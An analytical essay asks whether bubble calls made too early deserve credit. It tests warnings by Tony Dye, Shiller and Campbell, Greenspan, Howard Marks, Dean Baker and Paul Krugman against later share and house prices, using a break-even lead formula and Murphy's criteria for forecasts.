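# Does a correct bubble call with the wrong date count as a valuable prediction?

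## What a bubble call claims and what it can be credited for

A bubble call is a public statement that an asset, such as a share or a house, is priced far above what its future income can justify and that the price will fall. Some of the best-known calls came years before the fall, and people still disagree about how much credit the forecasters deserve.

Tony Dye, the chief investment officer of the London fund manager Phillips & Drew, began calling a bubble in British shares in 1995, when the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies on the London market, was approaching 4,000 points. By 1996 he was moving large sums of clients' money out of shares and into cash. The index kept climbing until the last trading day of 1999, when it peaked at 6,930, according to London Business School's *FTSE 100 beats all time high after 15 years*. Phillips & Drew dismissed him early in 2000. By 12 March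 2003 the index had fallen to a low of 3,287, according to The Independent's *FTSE 100 storms to highest since June 2001*. The Independent's obituary, *Tony Dye* (2008), treats the crash as his vindication. A columnist had argued the opposite in The Irish Times' *Fickle market means 'bear' forecast could be right or very wrong*, writing that "being right eventually doesn't count."

### Two meanings of "bubble"

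Economists have no agreed definition of a bubble, as Shiller (2014), in *Speculative Asset Prices*, concedes. The most common one compares the price with the fundamental value, which is the price that the asset's expected future income would justify. Engsted (2014), in *Fama on bubbles*, writes this as

P = F + B

where P is the price, B is the bubble, and F is the fundamental value: the sum of all expected future dividends, each marked down for the time investors must wait for it. Take a share that will pay £5 a year for ever, and investors who require a return of 5%. Its fundamental value is £100, so at a price of £150 the bubble is £50. But if investors have good reason to expect the dividend to grow by about 1.7% a year, the fundamental value is itself about £150 and there is no bubble. An overvaluation claim, the part of a bubble call that says prices are too high now, therefore always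 rests on a view of future growth and of the return investors ought to require. The fund manager Cliff Asness sets a stricter standard. In the summary by Alpha Architect (2013), he keeps the word for prices that no future outcome could justify.

The second definition comes from Eugene Fama, who shared the 2013 Nobel prize in economics with Robert Shiller. In his prize lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama 2013), he writes of an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". Engsted points out that Fama was describing how policy statements seemed to use the word "bubble". But Fama has since adopted the requirement himself. CIO's *You Can't Spot a Bubble, So Don't Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* quotes him: "A bubble has to be something with a predictable ending."

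That wording makes the forecast part of the definition of a bubble. Somebody who shows that prices are too high, but can show nothing about how they will fall, has not yet found a bubble under this definition, so the puzzle of a correct call with a wrong date hardly arises. Shiller rejects this definition. In the preface to the third edition of *Irrational Exuberance*, which De Goey quotes in *Define "Bubble"*, he grants that there may be little solid evidence of bubbles if "predictable" means that one can name the date, but says that this is not his definition. He describes a bubble as a social process in which news of rising prices spreads enthusiasm from person to person and draws in more and more buyers. His definition requires no date and no sudden burst.

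The same price can be a bubble by the first definition but not by the second. Engsted's example is the rational bubble, in which investors all know that the price is above fundamental value but hold the asset because the excess is growing fast enough to compensate them for the risk. Suppose the £50 excess has a one-in-five chance of vanishing each year. Investors who want a 5% annual return will hold the share only if the excess grows by about 31% in every year that it survives (0.8 × 1.3125 = 1.05). The excess has about an 11% chance of lasting ten years, but the expected price change is never negative, and nobody can say which year will be the last.

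The first definition is weak because observers can seldom check whether a price meets it. In a 2016 discussion for Chicago Booth Review, the behavioural economist Richard Thaler defined bubbles as prices above a rational valuation, and Fama asked how to test for that. Thaler conceded that clean tests exist only in odd cases, and that for something like the housing market "we only have a suspicion". One of the odd cases was a closed-end fund with the ticker symbol CUBA. Shares in a closed-end fund can trade at a different price from the value of what the fund owns. CUBA owned nothing in Cuba and had traded for years at 10 to 15% below the value of its holdings. When President Obama announced that he meant to relax relations with Cuba, the fund's price jumped to 70% above that value, although the holdings were worth no more than before. An observer could have called that a bubble the same day,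 without waiting for the price to fall.

### The parts of a call

Dye warned that shares were too expensive, which is an overvaluation claim, and that they would fall, which is a claim about direction. His warning also contained a timing claim, a stated or implied claim about when prices will fall. A manager who moves clients into cash implies that prices will fall soon enough to be worth waiting for. Some bubble calls also include the size of the fall, and some include a cause.

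Observers at the time already judged these parts separately. The Independent's *What Dye needs is a stock market crash* (1996) found nothing fundamentally wrong with Dye's thinking and accepted that the market was overvalued and would fall. It said his firm had got its timing badly wrong, and considered only the timing and extent of the coming correction to be in doubt.

Any part of a bubble call can be wrong even if the others are right. Late in 2002 Dye wrote to the Financial Times to predict an imminent crash in British house prices that would take at least 30% off the average home. It had not happened when he died in March 2008. A fall of 15% in the following year would have made him right about the direction but wrong about the size and date. As for the cause, the Asian crisis of 1997 and the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 both looked like the trigger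 he had been waiting for, until central banks cut interest rates and shares recovered. When Coggan (2005), in *Tony Dye*, asked him what might set off the next downturn, Dye thought the question was of little use, because even after the crash of 1987 people did not know what had caused it.

An overvalued share also doesn't have to fall in price. If the £150 share stays at £150 while its fundamental value grows from £100 by 5% a year, the overvaluation disappears in a little over eight years. A fairly priced market can also drop on bad news that nobody could have known in advance, making the person who called it a bubble look right. Forecasters can also get undeserved credit when people misremember their predictions. The economist Scott Sumner recalled on Econlib in 2014 that John Kenneth Galbraith declared a stock-market bubble in January 1987. Prices then rose nearly 1,000 points and fell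 nearly 1,000 points within the year, and some people later assumed that Galbraith had predicted the crash.

### Three kinds of credit

Crediting a call can mean saying that its claim was true, that the forecaster showed skill, or that the forecast was useful to somebody. Arguments about people who call bubbles early often switch between these meanings. Sumner concluded from a series of failed or mistimed calls that people should ignore bubble forecasts and that the concept of a bubble was useless. One of his readers, Chris Hallquist, replied that the examples looked like clear bubbles, but that their supposed predictors did not deserve credit. Hallquist's position is coherent because a claim can be true even if the person who made it was just lucky.

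Murphy's (1993) paper on weather forecasting, *What is a good forecast?*, separates consistency, the match between a forecast and what the forecaster really believes, from quality, the match between forecasts and what then happened, and from value, the benefit people gain by using the forecasts to make decisions. The truth of a bubble call falls under quality and its usefulness under value. Skill also requires evidence that the quality did not come from luck, which takes a run of forecasts and a standard to compare them with. A weather forecaster can supply that run in a few months, but somebody who calls bubbles may make three or four calls in a career.

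Consistency is the hardest to observe from outside. Brooks and Doswell (1996) applied Murphy's scheme to a set of weather forecasts and wrote that they could say nothing about consistency. Dye is an unusual case because there is some evidence. His colleagues told The Independent that he had personally staked more than was sensible on a Wall Street crash, so it seems safe to say that he meant his prediction.

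His skill is much harder to judge. The obituary credits him with leaving Japanese shares in the mid-1980s, but Japanese prices did not peak until December 1989, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Global Equity Markets* (2003). Later in 2003 he again called shares overvalued, and The Irish Times understood him to expect a decade of decline like Japan's. Three years after its March 2003 low, the FTSE 100 had risen by nearly 80%. Alongside the house-price letter, this is a thin and mixed record. It is consistent with a good eye for high prices, but also with a general tendency to warn. Fama complains in WABE's *What's A Bubble?* that the media look for a successful forecaster after each crash. Such a search will find someone whether or not any forecaster has skill.

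*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) quotes Murphy's remark that "forecasts possess no intrinsic value" and acquire it only by influencing decisions. Dye's forecast did influence decisions. The Telegraph's obituary, quoted in the blog post *Tony Dye RIP*, estimated that his clients had missed gains of some £8.5 billion by March 2000, and the firm's funds had shrunk from £60 billion to less than £35 billion. His claim was true and worth something to clients who stayed, but it harmed those who lost patience in 1999 and moved to a manager who held shares, because they had missed the earlier gains and then went without the protection.

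### The price test and the break-even lead

Because fundamental value is so hard to observe, critics often use a simpler price test, which a call passes if prices later fall below their level on the day it was made. Fama applied this test in his Nobel lecture to two famous early warnings, including Shiller's 1996 warning about US shares. Dye's call passes because the index later fell to 3,287, about 18% below its level of 4,000 at the time of the call.

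How early can a call be and still pass? Let the price on the day of the call be P, let it grow at a rate g a year for T years, and then let it fall by a share d of its peak. At the peak the price is P(1+g)^T, and at the bottom it is P(1+g)^T × (1−d). The call passes if this last figure is below P, which means that (1+g)^T must be smaller than 1/(1−d). Taking logarithms gives

T < ln(1/(1−d)) / ln(1+g)

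The right-hand side is the break-even lead, the longest time before the peak at which a call can be made and still pass the price test. With growth of 20% a year and a fall of 40%, it is 0.511/0.182, or about 2.8 years. With the same fall, it is 5.4 years at 10% growth and 1.5 years at 40% growth. Faster growth shortens the lead unless a deeper fall offsets it.

In *Bubbles for Fama*, Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) flagged every US industry since 1928 whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They found 40 cases, of which 21 crashed, meaning that prices fell at least 40% within two years. In those 21, prices peaked on average six months after the flag, at a level 30% higher. A 40% fall from that peak leaves the price 22% below its level at the flag, so a call made on the day of the flag would typically pass. At that rate of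 increase, a call made just under a year before the peak would break even, and one made eighteen months before it would fail.

Figures from the Reserve Bank of Australia can be used to compare the same bubble call across several markets. A hypothetical forecaster calls all of them overvalued in the last quarter of 1995, four and a quarter years before prices turned in early 2000. The bank gives the price changes, which can be used to calculate the yearly growth and the break-even lead.

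| Market | Rise to early 2000 | Fall to early 2003 | Net change | Growth a year | Break-even lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US (S&P 500) | 138% | 39% | +44% | 23% | 2.4 years |
| Euro area (STOXX) | 223% | 55% | +45% | 32% | 2.9 years |
| Germany (DAX) | 236% | 64% | +21% | 33% | 3.6 years |
| UK (FTSE) | 79% | 42% | +3% | 15% | 4.0 years |
| Australia (ASX 200) | 50% | 7% | +39% | 10% | 0.8 years |
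| Japan (Topix) | 14% | 50% | −43% | 3% | 22 years |

Only the Japanese call passes, and that market had already been falling for years when the call was made. The German call fails even though prices fell by almost two thirds, because they had more than tripled first. The British result depends on which days are compared. These quarterly figures give a gain of 3%, but comparing Dye's 4,000 with the lowest day of 2003 gives a loss of 18%.

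The formula also leaves out dividends, interest on cash and inflation. Dividends count against the caller, since those who keep their shares collect them. In Dye's case, a yield of a little under 3% a year would have cancelled the 18%. Interest favours the caller, because those who sold earn it on their cash. Suppose in the 20% and 40% example that shares yield 2%, cash pays 5% and the fall takes three years. Dividends alone shorten the break-even lead from 2.8 years to 2.3, but including interest as well lengthens it to about four. Inflation also favours the caller, because shares that return to their old price after seven years are worth less in real terms.

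A deeper difficulty is that fundamental value changes after the call. If a market is 30% above its fundamental value on the day of the call, and that value grows by 5% a year, it will reach the old price after 5.4 years. If a crash comes later than that and only brings prices back to fundamental value, the call will fail the price test even though the overvaluation claim was exactly right. Robert Simmons, another of Sumner's readers, made a similar point about housing: prices would normally rise by about 50% in nine years, so a modest net fall over that period is a large shortfall. The test can also err in the caller's favour, when bad luck lowers prices in a market that had been fairly priced.

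## Warnings about internet-era stocks, checked against later prices

American share prices climbed through most of the 1990s and peaked early in 2000. Newspapers tracked the boom with three indexes: the Dow Jones Industrial Average of 30 large companies, the broader S&P 500, and the Nasdaq Composite, which covers the exchange where most young technology companies traded. The best-known warnings came in late 1996, more than three years before the peak. Later prices support some warnings on one index but not on another, and several were not really bubble calls.

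### What the forecasters said in 1995 and 1996

On 25 November 1996 The Wall Street Journal reported Robert Shiller's view that share prices were at historic highs relative to past earnings. At such levels, he said, "either the fundamentals go up or the price goes down." That quotation gives no date, but the reporter's paraphrase in the next sentence does include a time frame: "At best, he expects the market to be stagnant for the next decade." The finance blogger Charlie Clarke searched for Shiller's first warning about the boom and found none earlier than this article.

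Eight days later Shiller and John Campbell, a Harvard economist, put their case to the governors of the Federal Reserve. In the Journal's later account of the meeting, excerpted in Investment Executive, Abby Joseph Cohen of Goldman Sachs told the governors why changes in the economy justified high prices, while Shiller and Campbell handed out ten pages of charts going back to 1872 and warned that the market would "at best" tread water and might crash. According to the profile *They called him "Mr. Bubble"*, one chart plotted the price-earnings ratio against the performance of share prices over the following decade. The magazine CFO also reported that the warning was about the next ten years. So although the word "decade" in the November article is not a direct quotation, Shiller does seem to have had that horizon in mind.

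Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, spoke at a dinner in Washington two days after the meeting. In the speech, *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society* (Greenspan, 1996), he observed that low inflation goes with higher share prices. He then asked "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values", leaving them open to long contractions like the one in Japan, and how the Fed should take this into account in setting interest rates. He made no bubble call by the definition used here, because he did not say that American shares were too expensive, or that they would fall, or when.

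Listeners took Greenspan's question about "irrational exuberance" to mean that prices were too high, according to Fortune (2025). The Los Angeles Times (1996) quoted an economist, David Jones, who thought Greenspan was worried that if the Dow reached 8,000 by the following spring, the Fed could not raise interest rates without causing a crash. Greenspan later wrote that he had "carefully hedged" his words, as R Street's *Alan Greenspan’s ‘irrational exuberance,’ then and now* notes. Later prices can neither refute nor vindicate his remark, because it was a question.

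Marks (2000), in *Irrational Exuberance*, recalls that the Dow dropped 145 points in the first half-hour of trading the day after the speech. It closed only 55 points down, according to Elfenbein (2014), in *Irrational Exuberance Turns 18*, and it ended the year close to its level before the speech.

The Economist's *How to spot a bubble* lists several well-known investors who also sounded worried. In 1995 Ray Dalio, the founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, said that "we're approaching a blow-off phase of the US stockmarket", and Peter Lynch, the former manager of Fidelity's Magellan fund, thought that "not enough investors are worried". In 1996 Howard Marks, the co-founder of Oaktree Capital Management, complained that every cab driver wanted to talk about hot stocks. According to the article, all of them were right eventually.

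Lynch's remark is about the mood of investors and makes no claim about value or date. Dalio's sentence does contain a timing claim, because a blow-off is the last, steepest part of a rise before a fall, but it forecast a rise first. Marks's line about cab drivers comes from a client memo, *Will It Be Different This Time?* (1996), in which he worried about high prices but explicitly declined to make a bubble call. He wrote that his firm could not say when a market pullback would start, how bad it would be, "or even that there definitely will be one." He predicted only that markets would go on moving in cycles and that a fall would follow every rise. He also admitted that he might be too cautious, and told clients that Oaktree stayed fully invested.

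That leaves Shiller and Campbell with the only warning of the group that has a claim about value, a direction and a horizon.

### The valuation model

Campbell and Shiller (2001) explain the reasoning behind their testimony in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*. They begin with the dividend–price ratio, a year's dividends divided by the share price, which had averaged 4.65% since 1872. If the ratio stays within its historical range, it must eventually rise from an unusually low level. For that to happen, either dividends must grow unusually fast or prices must fall or grow unusually slowly. If share prices followed a random walk, so that nobody could predict their changes, the adjustment would have to come entirely from dividends.

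The ratio had crossed its average 29 times. For each starting year, the two economists measured how much dividends and prices changed, after inflation, before the next crossing. The ratio had returned to its average mainly through changes in prices, since the starting ratio explained 63% of the variation in price growth but only a quarter of 1% of the variation in dividend growth.

The 63% figure overstates how well the model forecasts, because each measurement ends on a date that nobody could have known beforehand. Campbell and Shiller acknowledge that "we do not know when the dividend–price ratio will next cross its ...". The gap between crossings had ranged from one year to twenty.

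They therefore repeated the exercise with fixed horizons. Over one year, the dividend–price ratio explained less than 1% of the variation in price changes. Over ten years it explained 9%, while a second ratio, the price divided by average real earnings over the past ten years, explained 30%. Investors now call the second ratio CAPE, for cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio. The Economist finds the same pattern in American data from 1990 to 2024, where a high CAPE was clearly linked to poor returns over ten years but had no link to returns over one. Shiller probably spoke of a decade because his method had some predictive power over that horizon, although CAPE left 70% of the variation in ten-year price growth unexplained.

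The statistical evidence is also limited, because ten-year periods that start in successive years overlap and 125 years of data contain only about a dozen independent decades. To test whether chance could explain their main result, Campbell and Shiller generated 100,000 artificial histories in which share prices followed a random walk. None showed as strong a link between the dividend–price ratio and price growth up to the next crossing as the real record did. Among other countries, Australia, Canada and Britain resembled the United States, but in France, Germany, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland mainly dividends adjusted, in samples of about thirty years or less.

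### The price test

On the day of Greenspan's speech the S&P 500 closed at 744 and the Nasdaq at 1,300. In March 2000 they peaked at 1,527 and 5,049. They then fell until 9 October 2002, when they closed at 777 and 1,114. After a recovery and a second crash, they closed at 677 and 1,269 on 9 March 2009.

The table gives the change from the day of the speech to each low. The figures with dividends are estimates that assume S&P 500 companies paid about 1.5% a year up to 2002 and 1.7% a year over the whole period to 2009. Consumer prices had risen about 14% by the first low and 34% by the second.

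| Measure | To October 2002 | To March 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, prices only | +4% | −9% |
| S&P 500, with dividends | +14% | +12% |
| S&P 500, with dividends, after inflation | 0% | −17% |
| Nasdaq, prices only | −14% | −2% |
| Nasdaq, prices only, after inflation | −25% | −27% |

On prices alone, a warning about the S&P 500 on that day fails at the first low and passes at the second. If dividends are included, it fails at both. If inflation is included as well, the index is level at the first low, and the warning passes at the second. A warning about the Nasdaq passes at both lows on prices alone. Dividends would have had to average 2.7% a year to cancel the Nasdaq's loss to October 2002, and technology companies paid far less than that. But a yield of 0.2% a year would have been enough to cancel its loss to March 2009.

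The break-even lead explains why the two indexes disagree. From the speech to its peak, 3.3 years later, the Nasdaq grew by about 52% a year. It then lost 78%. The break-even lead is therefore

ln(1/0.22) / ln(1.52) = 1.51 / 0.42 ≈ 3.6 years

and the speech passes with about four months to spare. The S&P 500 grew by about 24% a year and then lost 49%, which gives a break-even lead of 3.1 years. On that index the speech came about two months too early. The Nasdaq's far deeper fall slightly more than made up for its faster rise.

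The warnings of 1995 came too early to pass the break-even test. According to The Economist, the Nasdaq rose nearly twelvefold between the start of 1995 and March 2000, and its low after the crash was still twice its starting level. These figures fit the Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest non-financial companies, better than the Composite. They imply growth of about 61% a year and a fall of 83%, which would have returned the index to its level roughly 3.7 years before the peak (the break-even lead). A bubble call made at the start of 1995 was therefore about a year and a half too early, and one made that December was still some months too early.

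These results are so close that small differences in the starting date decide whether a warning passes. Marks gives the Dow's level on the day of his memo as 6,547, and its lowest close in March 2009 was within a point of that. When Greenspan spoke ten days after the memo, the Dow was 110 points lower. The Dow therefore fell back to its level at the memo but not to its level at the speech, so the speech fails on this measure. That difference doesn't show that Marks understood the market better than Greenspan did.

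It is also doubtful that the second low, in March 2009, should count in favor of a warning given in 1996. It came more than twelve years later, after the S&P 500 had set a new record in October 2007 and after a banking crisis that began in American housing. The claim that stocks were overvalued in 1996 gave no reason to expect that crisis. If any later crash could confirm a warning, a forecaster would only have to wait for one that was deep enough.

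R Street found that the Nasdaq, adjusted for inflation, was back at its December 1996 level by September 2001. In the same article, R Street calculated that a warning at the end of November 1998 would have been perfectly timed. That was two years after the speech, and the Nasdaq had not yet begun the steepest part of its climb.

Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Knowledge at Wharton that "the bubble was very narrow." Technology shares reached about 65 times earnings, but without them the price-earnings ratio of the index he was discussing stayed in the twenties, and he never thought the rest of the market was overvalued. Shiller and Campbell had made their claim about the whole market. If Siegel is right, the Nasdaq's collapse confirms a narrower claim than theirs, and the S&P 500 is the fairer test, though their claim does worse on it.

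### The case against credit

Clarke compared Shiller's forecast that shares would not rise over ten years with later prices. In the decade after the article of November 1996, shares rose by 90%, or 6.6% a year, and the Nasdaq rose by 95%. Clarke concludes that Shiller "seems to have missed the bubble in its entirety", since by 2006 prices had been through the whole boom and crash and were still far above their starting point. Consumer prices rose by about 27% over the decade, so shares still gained nearly 50% after inflation.

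This is the strictest of the tests and in one way the fairest, because it holds the forecaster to the date he gave. The decade happened to end during another boom, and in March 2009 the S&P 500 was about 11% below its level on the day of the article. But a forecaster who names a horizon takes the risk that it will end at a bad time for the forecast, and extending the period by two and a half years to get a better result would change the forecast.

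Fama discussed the episode in his Nobel lecture, in a passage that Econlib reprints. He cited an index of nearly all US shares, with dividends reinvested, that stood at 1,518 on the day of Shiller's testimony, reached 3,191 in September 2000 and fell to 1,739 in March 2003. At that point, which he took to be the low, the index was about 15% above its level on the day of the warning, or about 5% above without dividends. Fama saw little evidence that prices had been irrationally high in 1996, "unless they have been irrationally high ever since."

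Some of his choices can be questioned. The S&P 500 was 3% lower in October 2002 than on the day he picked, and using that earlier date would shrink the gain without dividends to about 2%. He also left out March 2009, although with dividends included his verdict would probably have been the same there. More seriously, he compared shares with their own past level rather than with other investments. Money in short-term US government bills would have grown by roughly 30% between December 1996 and early 2003, about twice as much as the shares. Over those six years shares returned almost nothing after inflation, which is close to what Shiller and Campbell had warned of, so their prediction looked good in 2003, though it looked bad again by 2006.

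Later prices also don't measure what shares were worth in 1996, because fundamental value grew in the meantime. But Fama's figures show that the crash of 2000 to 2002 erased less than the market had gained since the warning. Shiller himself later wrote that Greenspan's speech came "near the beginning" of the great speculative upsurge. Most of the excess that disappeared in the crash therefore did not yet exist when Shiller testified, so the crash is weak evidence that the prices he warned about were too high.

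### The defence, and how much it concedes

Shiller's best defence is that his model forecast low returns over long periods and gave no date for a fall. Campbell and Shiller took roughly this position in 2001. They reported that the S&P 500 had risen by 80% after inflation since their testimony, conceded that the market "did not immediately move to encourage faith in our theory", and maintained that the testimony had become even more relevant. The model explains almost nothing about next year's prices, so it could not have predicted a crash in 1997 or 1998. It explains only 30% of the variation over a decade, so one decade that contradicts its forecast does not refute it.

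Clarke accepts the defence but replies that it leaves Shiller little to take credit for. He writes that when prices are high relative to fundamentals, either the fundamentals go up "or the prices will rise ...", a statement "the whole finance profession can get behind." He thinks this is what happened, since shares returned 6.6% a year against a long-term average of 9.55%.

His numbers probably overstate the slowdown. The S&P 500 rose by about 85% over those ten years without dividends, so the 6.6% appears to exclude them, while the long-term average of 9.55% appears to include them. With dividends, shares returned about 8% a year, roughly one and a half percentage points below that average. A difference that small is hard to distinguish from chance over a single decade.

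Clarke is right about what the profession accepts. Cochrane (2013), a financial economist then at the University of Chicago and a colleague of Fama's, writes that regressions Fama and Kenneth French ran from the mid-1970s onwards led to the same finding as Shiller's work. When prices are high relative to dividends, later dividends are on average no higher, and long-run returns are lower. The pattern holds for shares, bonds, currencies and property, and Cochrane calls these "the facts, which are not in debate."

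The two sides disagree about the cause. Fama thinks investors accept lower returns in good times because they can bear risk more easily then, and demand higher ones in a recession, when they may lose their jobs. Shiller thinks returns vary too much for this to be the reason, and blames waves of optimism and pessimism. Cochrane argues that price data alone can't settle this, since each camp can explain any high price after the fact. Someone would have to measure investors' willingness to take risk, or their optimism, independently of prices. If Cochrane is right, even a crash on the predicted date would not have proved Shiller's account of why prices were high.

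Shiller's forecast did, however, go further than the consensus. In late 1996 a ten-year US government bond yielded a little over 6%. If share prices stagnated and dividends came to about 2% a year, shares would return at most 2% a year, some four points less than a safe bond. In good times investors might well accept a smaller extra return for holding shares, but it is hard to see why they would knowingly accept a lower return than the bond's. An economist of Fama's school would have denied this part of the forecast, so it could have earned Shiller real credit if it had come true. But over the ten years to November 2006 shares beat the bond by about two points a year.

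Shiller and Campbell were right about the part of their forecast that most financial economists shared, but their own addition to it was wrong at the horizon they chose.

### The calls of early 2000

Two of the people who had worried in 1996, Marks and Shiller, warned again just before the peak. In *bubble.com*, dated 2 January 2000, Marks (2000) called the evidence of an overheated market in technology, internet and telecommunications shares overwhelming. He also described his own recent caution about the stock market as "wrong." Shiller's book *Irrational Exuberance* came out in March, the month the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq peaked. Siegel, who had championed shares for the long run, joined them on 14 March, calling big technology stocks "a sucker bet" in the Wall Street Journal. Marks notes that the Nasdaq was 5% higher ten days later.

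Later prices clearly supported these warnings. The Nasdaq ended 1999 at 4,069 and rose another 24% in ten weeks, but by October 2002 it was 73% below its level when Marks wrote. By 14 April 2000, the 14 internet companies named in his memo had already lost 50% on average, and only Charles Schwab and Priceline were above their prices at the end of 1999. In a postscript that May, he wrote that he had been complaining about market excesses "for far too long" and would not miss the chance to celebrate. In *On Bubble Watch*, Marks (2025) credits the memo because it was right and because "it was right fast." He also quotes the adage "being too far ahead of your time is indistinguishable from being wrong," which he learned in the 1970s.

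The timing of their warnings in 2000 does not show that Marks and Shiller had learned to time the market. Marks gave no date in 1996, and neither he nor Shiller gave one in 2000. Marks told his clients in May that he did not make predictions of that sort. A book takes months to write and print, so the release of Shiller's book at the peak was partly due to the publisher's schedule.

By the start of 2000, though, prices were much further from any measure of value. They stood at 44.9 times average real earnings over the past decade, compared with a pre-boom high of 28.0 in 1929. When Greenspan spoke, the market had risen by about 64% in two years, short of the doubling that Greenwood and colleagues require before they flag an industry as a possible bubble. By the end of the decade, their rule had flagged four technology industries: software, hardware, electronic equipment, and measuring and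 control equipment.

Marks's claim was also far more specific. In 1996 he had listed general signs of complacency, such as rising consumer debt and talk of an end to the business cycle, but in 2000 he named companies and cited their financial results. Akamai, a firm that speeds up the delivery of web pages, had lost $28 million on sales of $1.3 million in nine months, and the market valued it at $29 billion. Webvan, an online grocer, had lost $95 million on revenue of $4.2 million. A reader didn't need a theory about the average dividend–price ratio since 1872 to check whether any plausible growth would justify such prices.

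The valuation model also did much better from this starting point. Campbell and Shiller used the dividend–price ratio of January 2000 to forecast that the logarithm of real share prices would fall by 0.6 over ten years, a loss of about 45%. The paper gives the loss as 55%, which is actually the share of value that would remain. The S&P 500 fell from 1,469 at the end of 1999 to 1,115 at the end of 2009, a loss of about 40% after inflation. With dividends included, the model implied a real loss of about 36%, and the actual loss was about 30%. Shares did far worse than government bonds over the decade, so this time the part of the forecast that went beyond the consensus came true.

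The economists distrusted a straight line drawn through the older data because the ratios were so far outside their historical range. The CAPE version of the model also predicted a fall too large for them to find credible. They settled on a "poor long-term outlook", which was vaguer than the equation's forecast and turned out to be right.

The model's one success and one failure are not independent results, because the two decades overlap by almost seven years and contain the same crash. The 1996 forecast failed mainly because its decade began with the three years of steep gains before the peak and ended before the second crash. The decade covered by the 2000 forecast began after those gains and included both crashes.

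## Warnings about US housing, and whether the earlier caller deserves more credit

American house prices kept rising while American shares lost half their value between 2000 and 2002. House prices peaked in the second quarter of 2006 and reached their low in early 2012. Dean Baker, co-director of the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank, called a housing bubble in August 2002. The economist Paul Krugman made the same call in his New York Times column in August 2005, and Baker repeated it that November with a colleague, David Rosnick. Many people give Baker extra credit for warning three years before Krugman. Scott Sumner, the economist who considers the concept of a bubble useless, thinks the later calls were better.

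### What the callers said

Baker (2002), in *The Run-Up in Home Prices*, compared house prices with rents. Since 1995 sale prices had risen by 47%, nearly 30% more than inflation, while rents had outpaced inflation by just under 10%. Like dividends on a share, rent is the income an owner gets from a house, or the expense the owner saves by living in it. Baker argued that if people had simply wanted more housing, rents and prices should have risen together. But rent increases had begun to slow, and 9.1% of rental homes were empty in early 2002, the highest share since records began in 1960.

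Baker also considered explanations other than a bubble. Family incomes had grown by 2.3% a year between 1993 and 2000, but from 1947 to 1973 they had grown by more than 3.1% a year with only a modest effect on the relative price of housing. Mortgage rates were the lowest since the 1960s, but the real rate, after subtracting the past year's inflation, was almost 5.3%, compared with 4.5% in 1993. If buyers expected inflation to go back up to 2.5%, the real rate was 3.9%. Baker concluded that prices would fall by 22% if the whole gap between prices and rents closed, and by 11% if half of it did. He expected a surge in mortgage defaults that could put the financial system under serious stress.

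He concludes only that the process "must eventually come to an end." But earlier in the paper he thought it likely that house prices would follow rents "in the months ahead", first by growing more slowly and later by falling in real terms, possibly even in nominal ones. He was wrong about the timing. The Case-Shiller national index, which tracks repeat sales of the same homes, rose by 10% in the year after the paper and by about 15% in each of the next two years. These figures are based on the quarterly values in FRED's *S&P CoreLogic Case-Shiller U.S. National Home Price Index*, which run up to 2014.

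Krugman's column of 8 August 2005 relied more on local evidence. In a passage quoted in Reason Foundation's *Zoning and the Housing Bubble*, he divided the country into "Flatland", where building is easy and construction costs determine prices, and the coastal "Zoned Zone", where crowding and land-use rules make building hard. He argued that a bubble could start only in the Zoned Zone. According to Brownstoner's summary, he noted that prices since 2000 had risen by 77% in New York, 96% in Miami and 118% in San Diego, and that the number of houses for sale in San Diego had doubled in a year. He also cited a sense of frenzy that reminded him of shares in 1999. In *Krugman on Housing Bust*, the housing blog Calculated Risk (2005) agreed with him but thought the column "doesn't come close" to proving there was a bubble.

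Krugman expected the bubble to end "not with a pop, but with a hiss." When a boom ends, sellers hold out for the old prices, so at first sales fall and unsold houses pile up, and prices often keep rising for a while. In the opening that Ackman (2005) reprints, he added that the process might already have started. Later that month, he told a conference in Brazil that the bubble would burst "in the spring of next year", according to a Reuters report quoted in *Krugman* (Calculated Risk, 2005). He warned that this forecast might well be wrong, and said he would be surprised if the bubble lasted another three years. The index peaked that spring, and by the third quarter of 2008 it had fallen 21% from the peak.

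*Will a Bursting Bubble Trouble Bernanke?* (Baker and Rosnick, 2005) extended Baker's earlier comparison. Real house prices had risen 55% in eight years, 51 percentage points more than rents. Builders were on course to complete two million homes that year, 43% above the average for 1980 to 1996, even though population growth was slowing. Households as a whole were spending more than their income. Incomes had often grown faster in the past without a comparable rise in house prices.

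The two economists also listed six local precedents from before 1997, in which a city's house prices had risen at least 35 percentage points more than its rents in about eight years. Real prices then fell by 22 to 32% in New York, Boston, Honolulu and San Francisco, hardly changed in Seattle, and rose by another 48% in Portland. The method therefore had a respectable record, but on very few cases. On timing, they wrote only that the rise was likely to reverse "at some point in the future". Baker's earlier call was more definite about timing than this one.

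### Sumner's case for the later calls

Sumner set out his argument in *Bubble predictions*, a September 2010 post on his blog, TheMoneyIllusion. He reasoned that to call a bubble is to claim that prices are already too high, so later prices have to be compared with the price on the day of the call. If prices rise by half after a warning and then fall back to where they were, the fall has only undone a rise that the forecaster did not predict.

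He read rough prices off a chart: 200 in 2002, 300 in 2005, 350 in 2006 and 250 in 2010. Prices in 2010 were a sixth lower than in 2005, so the callers of 2005 were right. They were 25% higher than in 2002, which he took to be close to inflation, so he scored Baker's first call as neutral. He added that it would have been a win if real prices had been lower in 2010 than in 2002, and a loss if they had been higher.

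Sumner's analogy is John Kenneth Galbraith's stock-market warning of January 1987. By Sumner's figures, the Dow was about 1,700 both when Galbraith gave the warning and after the October crash, so investors who sold on his advice gained nothing. Very few people today would say the Dow was too high at 1,700. A useful warning would have come in August, when the index reached 2,700.

These figures are slightly unfair to Galbraith. The Dow ended 1986 at 1,896 and closed at 1,739 on 19 October 1987, so his warning briefly passed the price test, but the index finished the year at 1,939. Andy Harless, one of Sumner's readers, also pointed out that warning of a crash is different from claiming that shares are overvalued. Someone who expected a crash could have kept buying options that pay out when prices plunge. Sumner granted the distinction but was fairly sure Galbraith had meant shares were overvalued.

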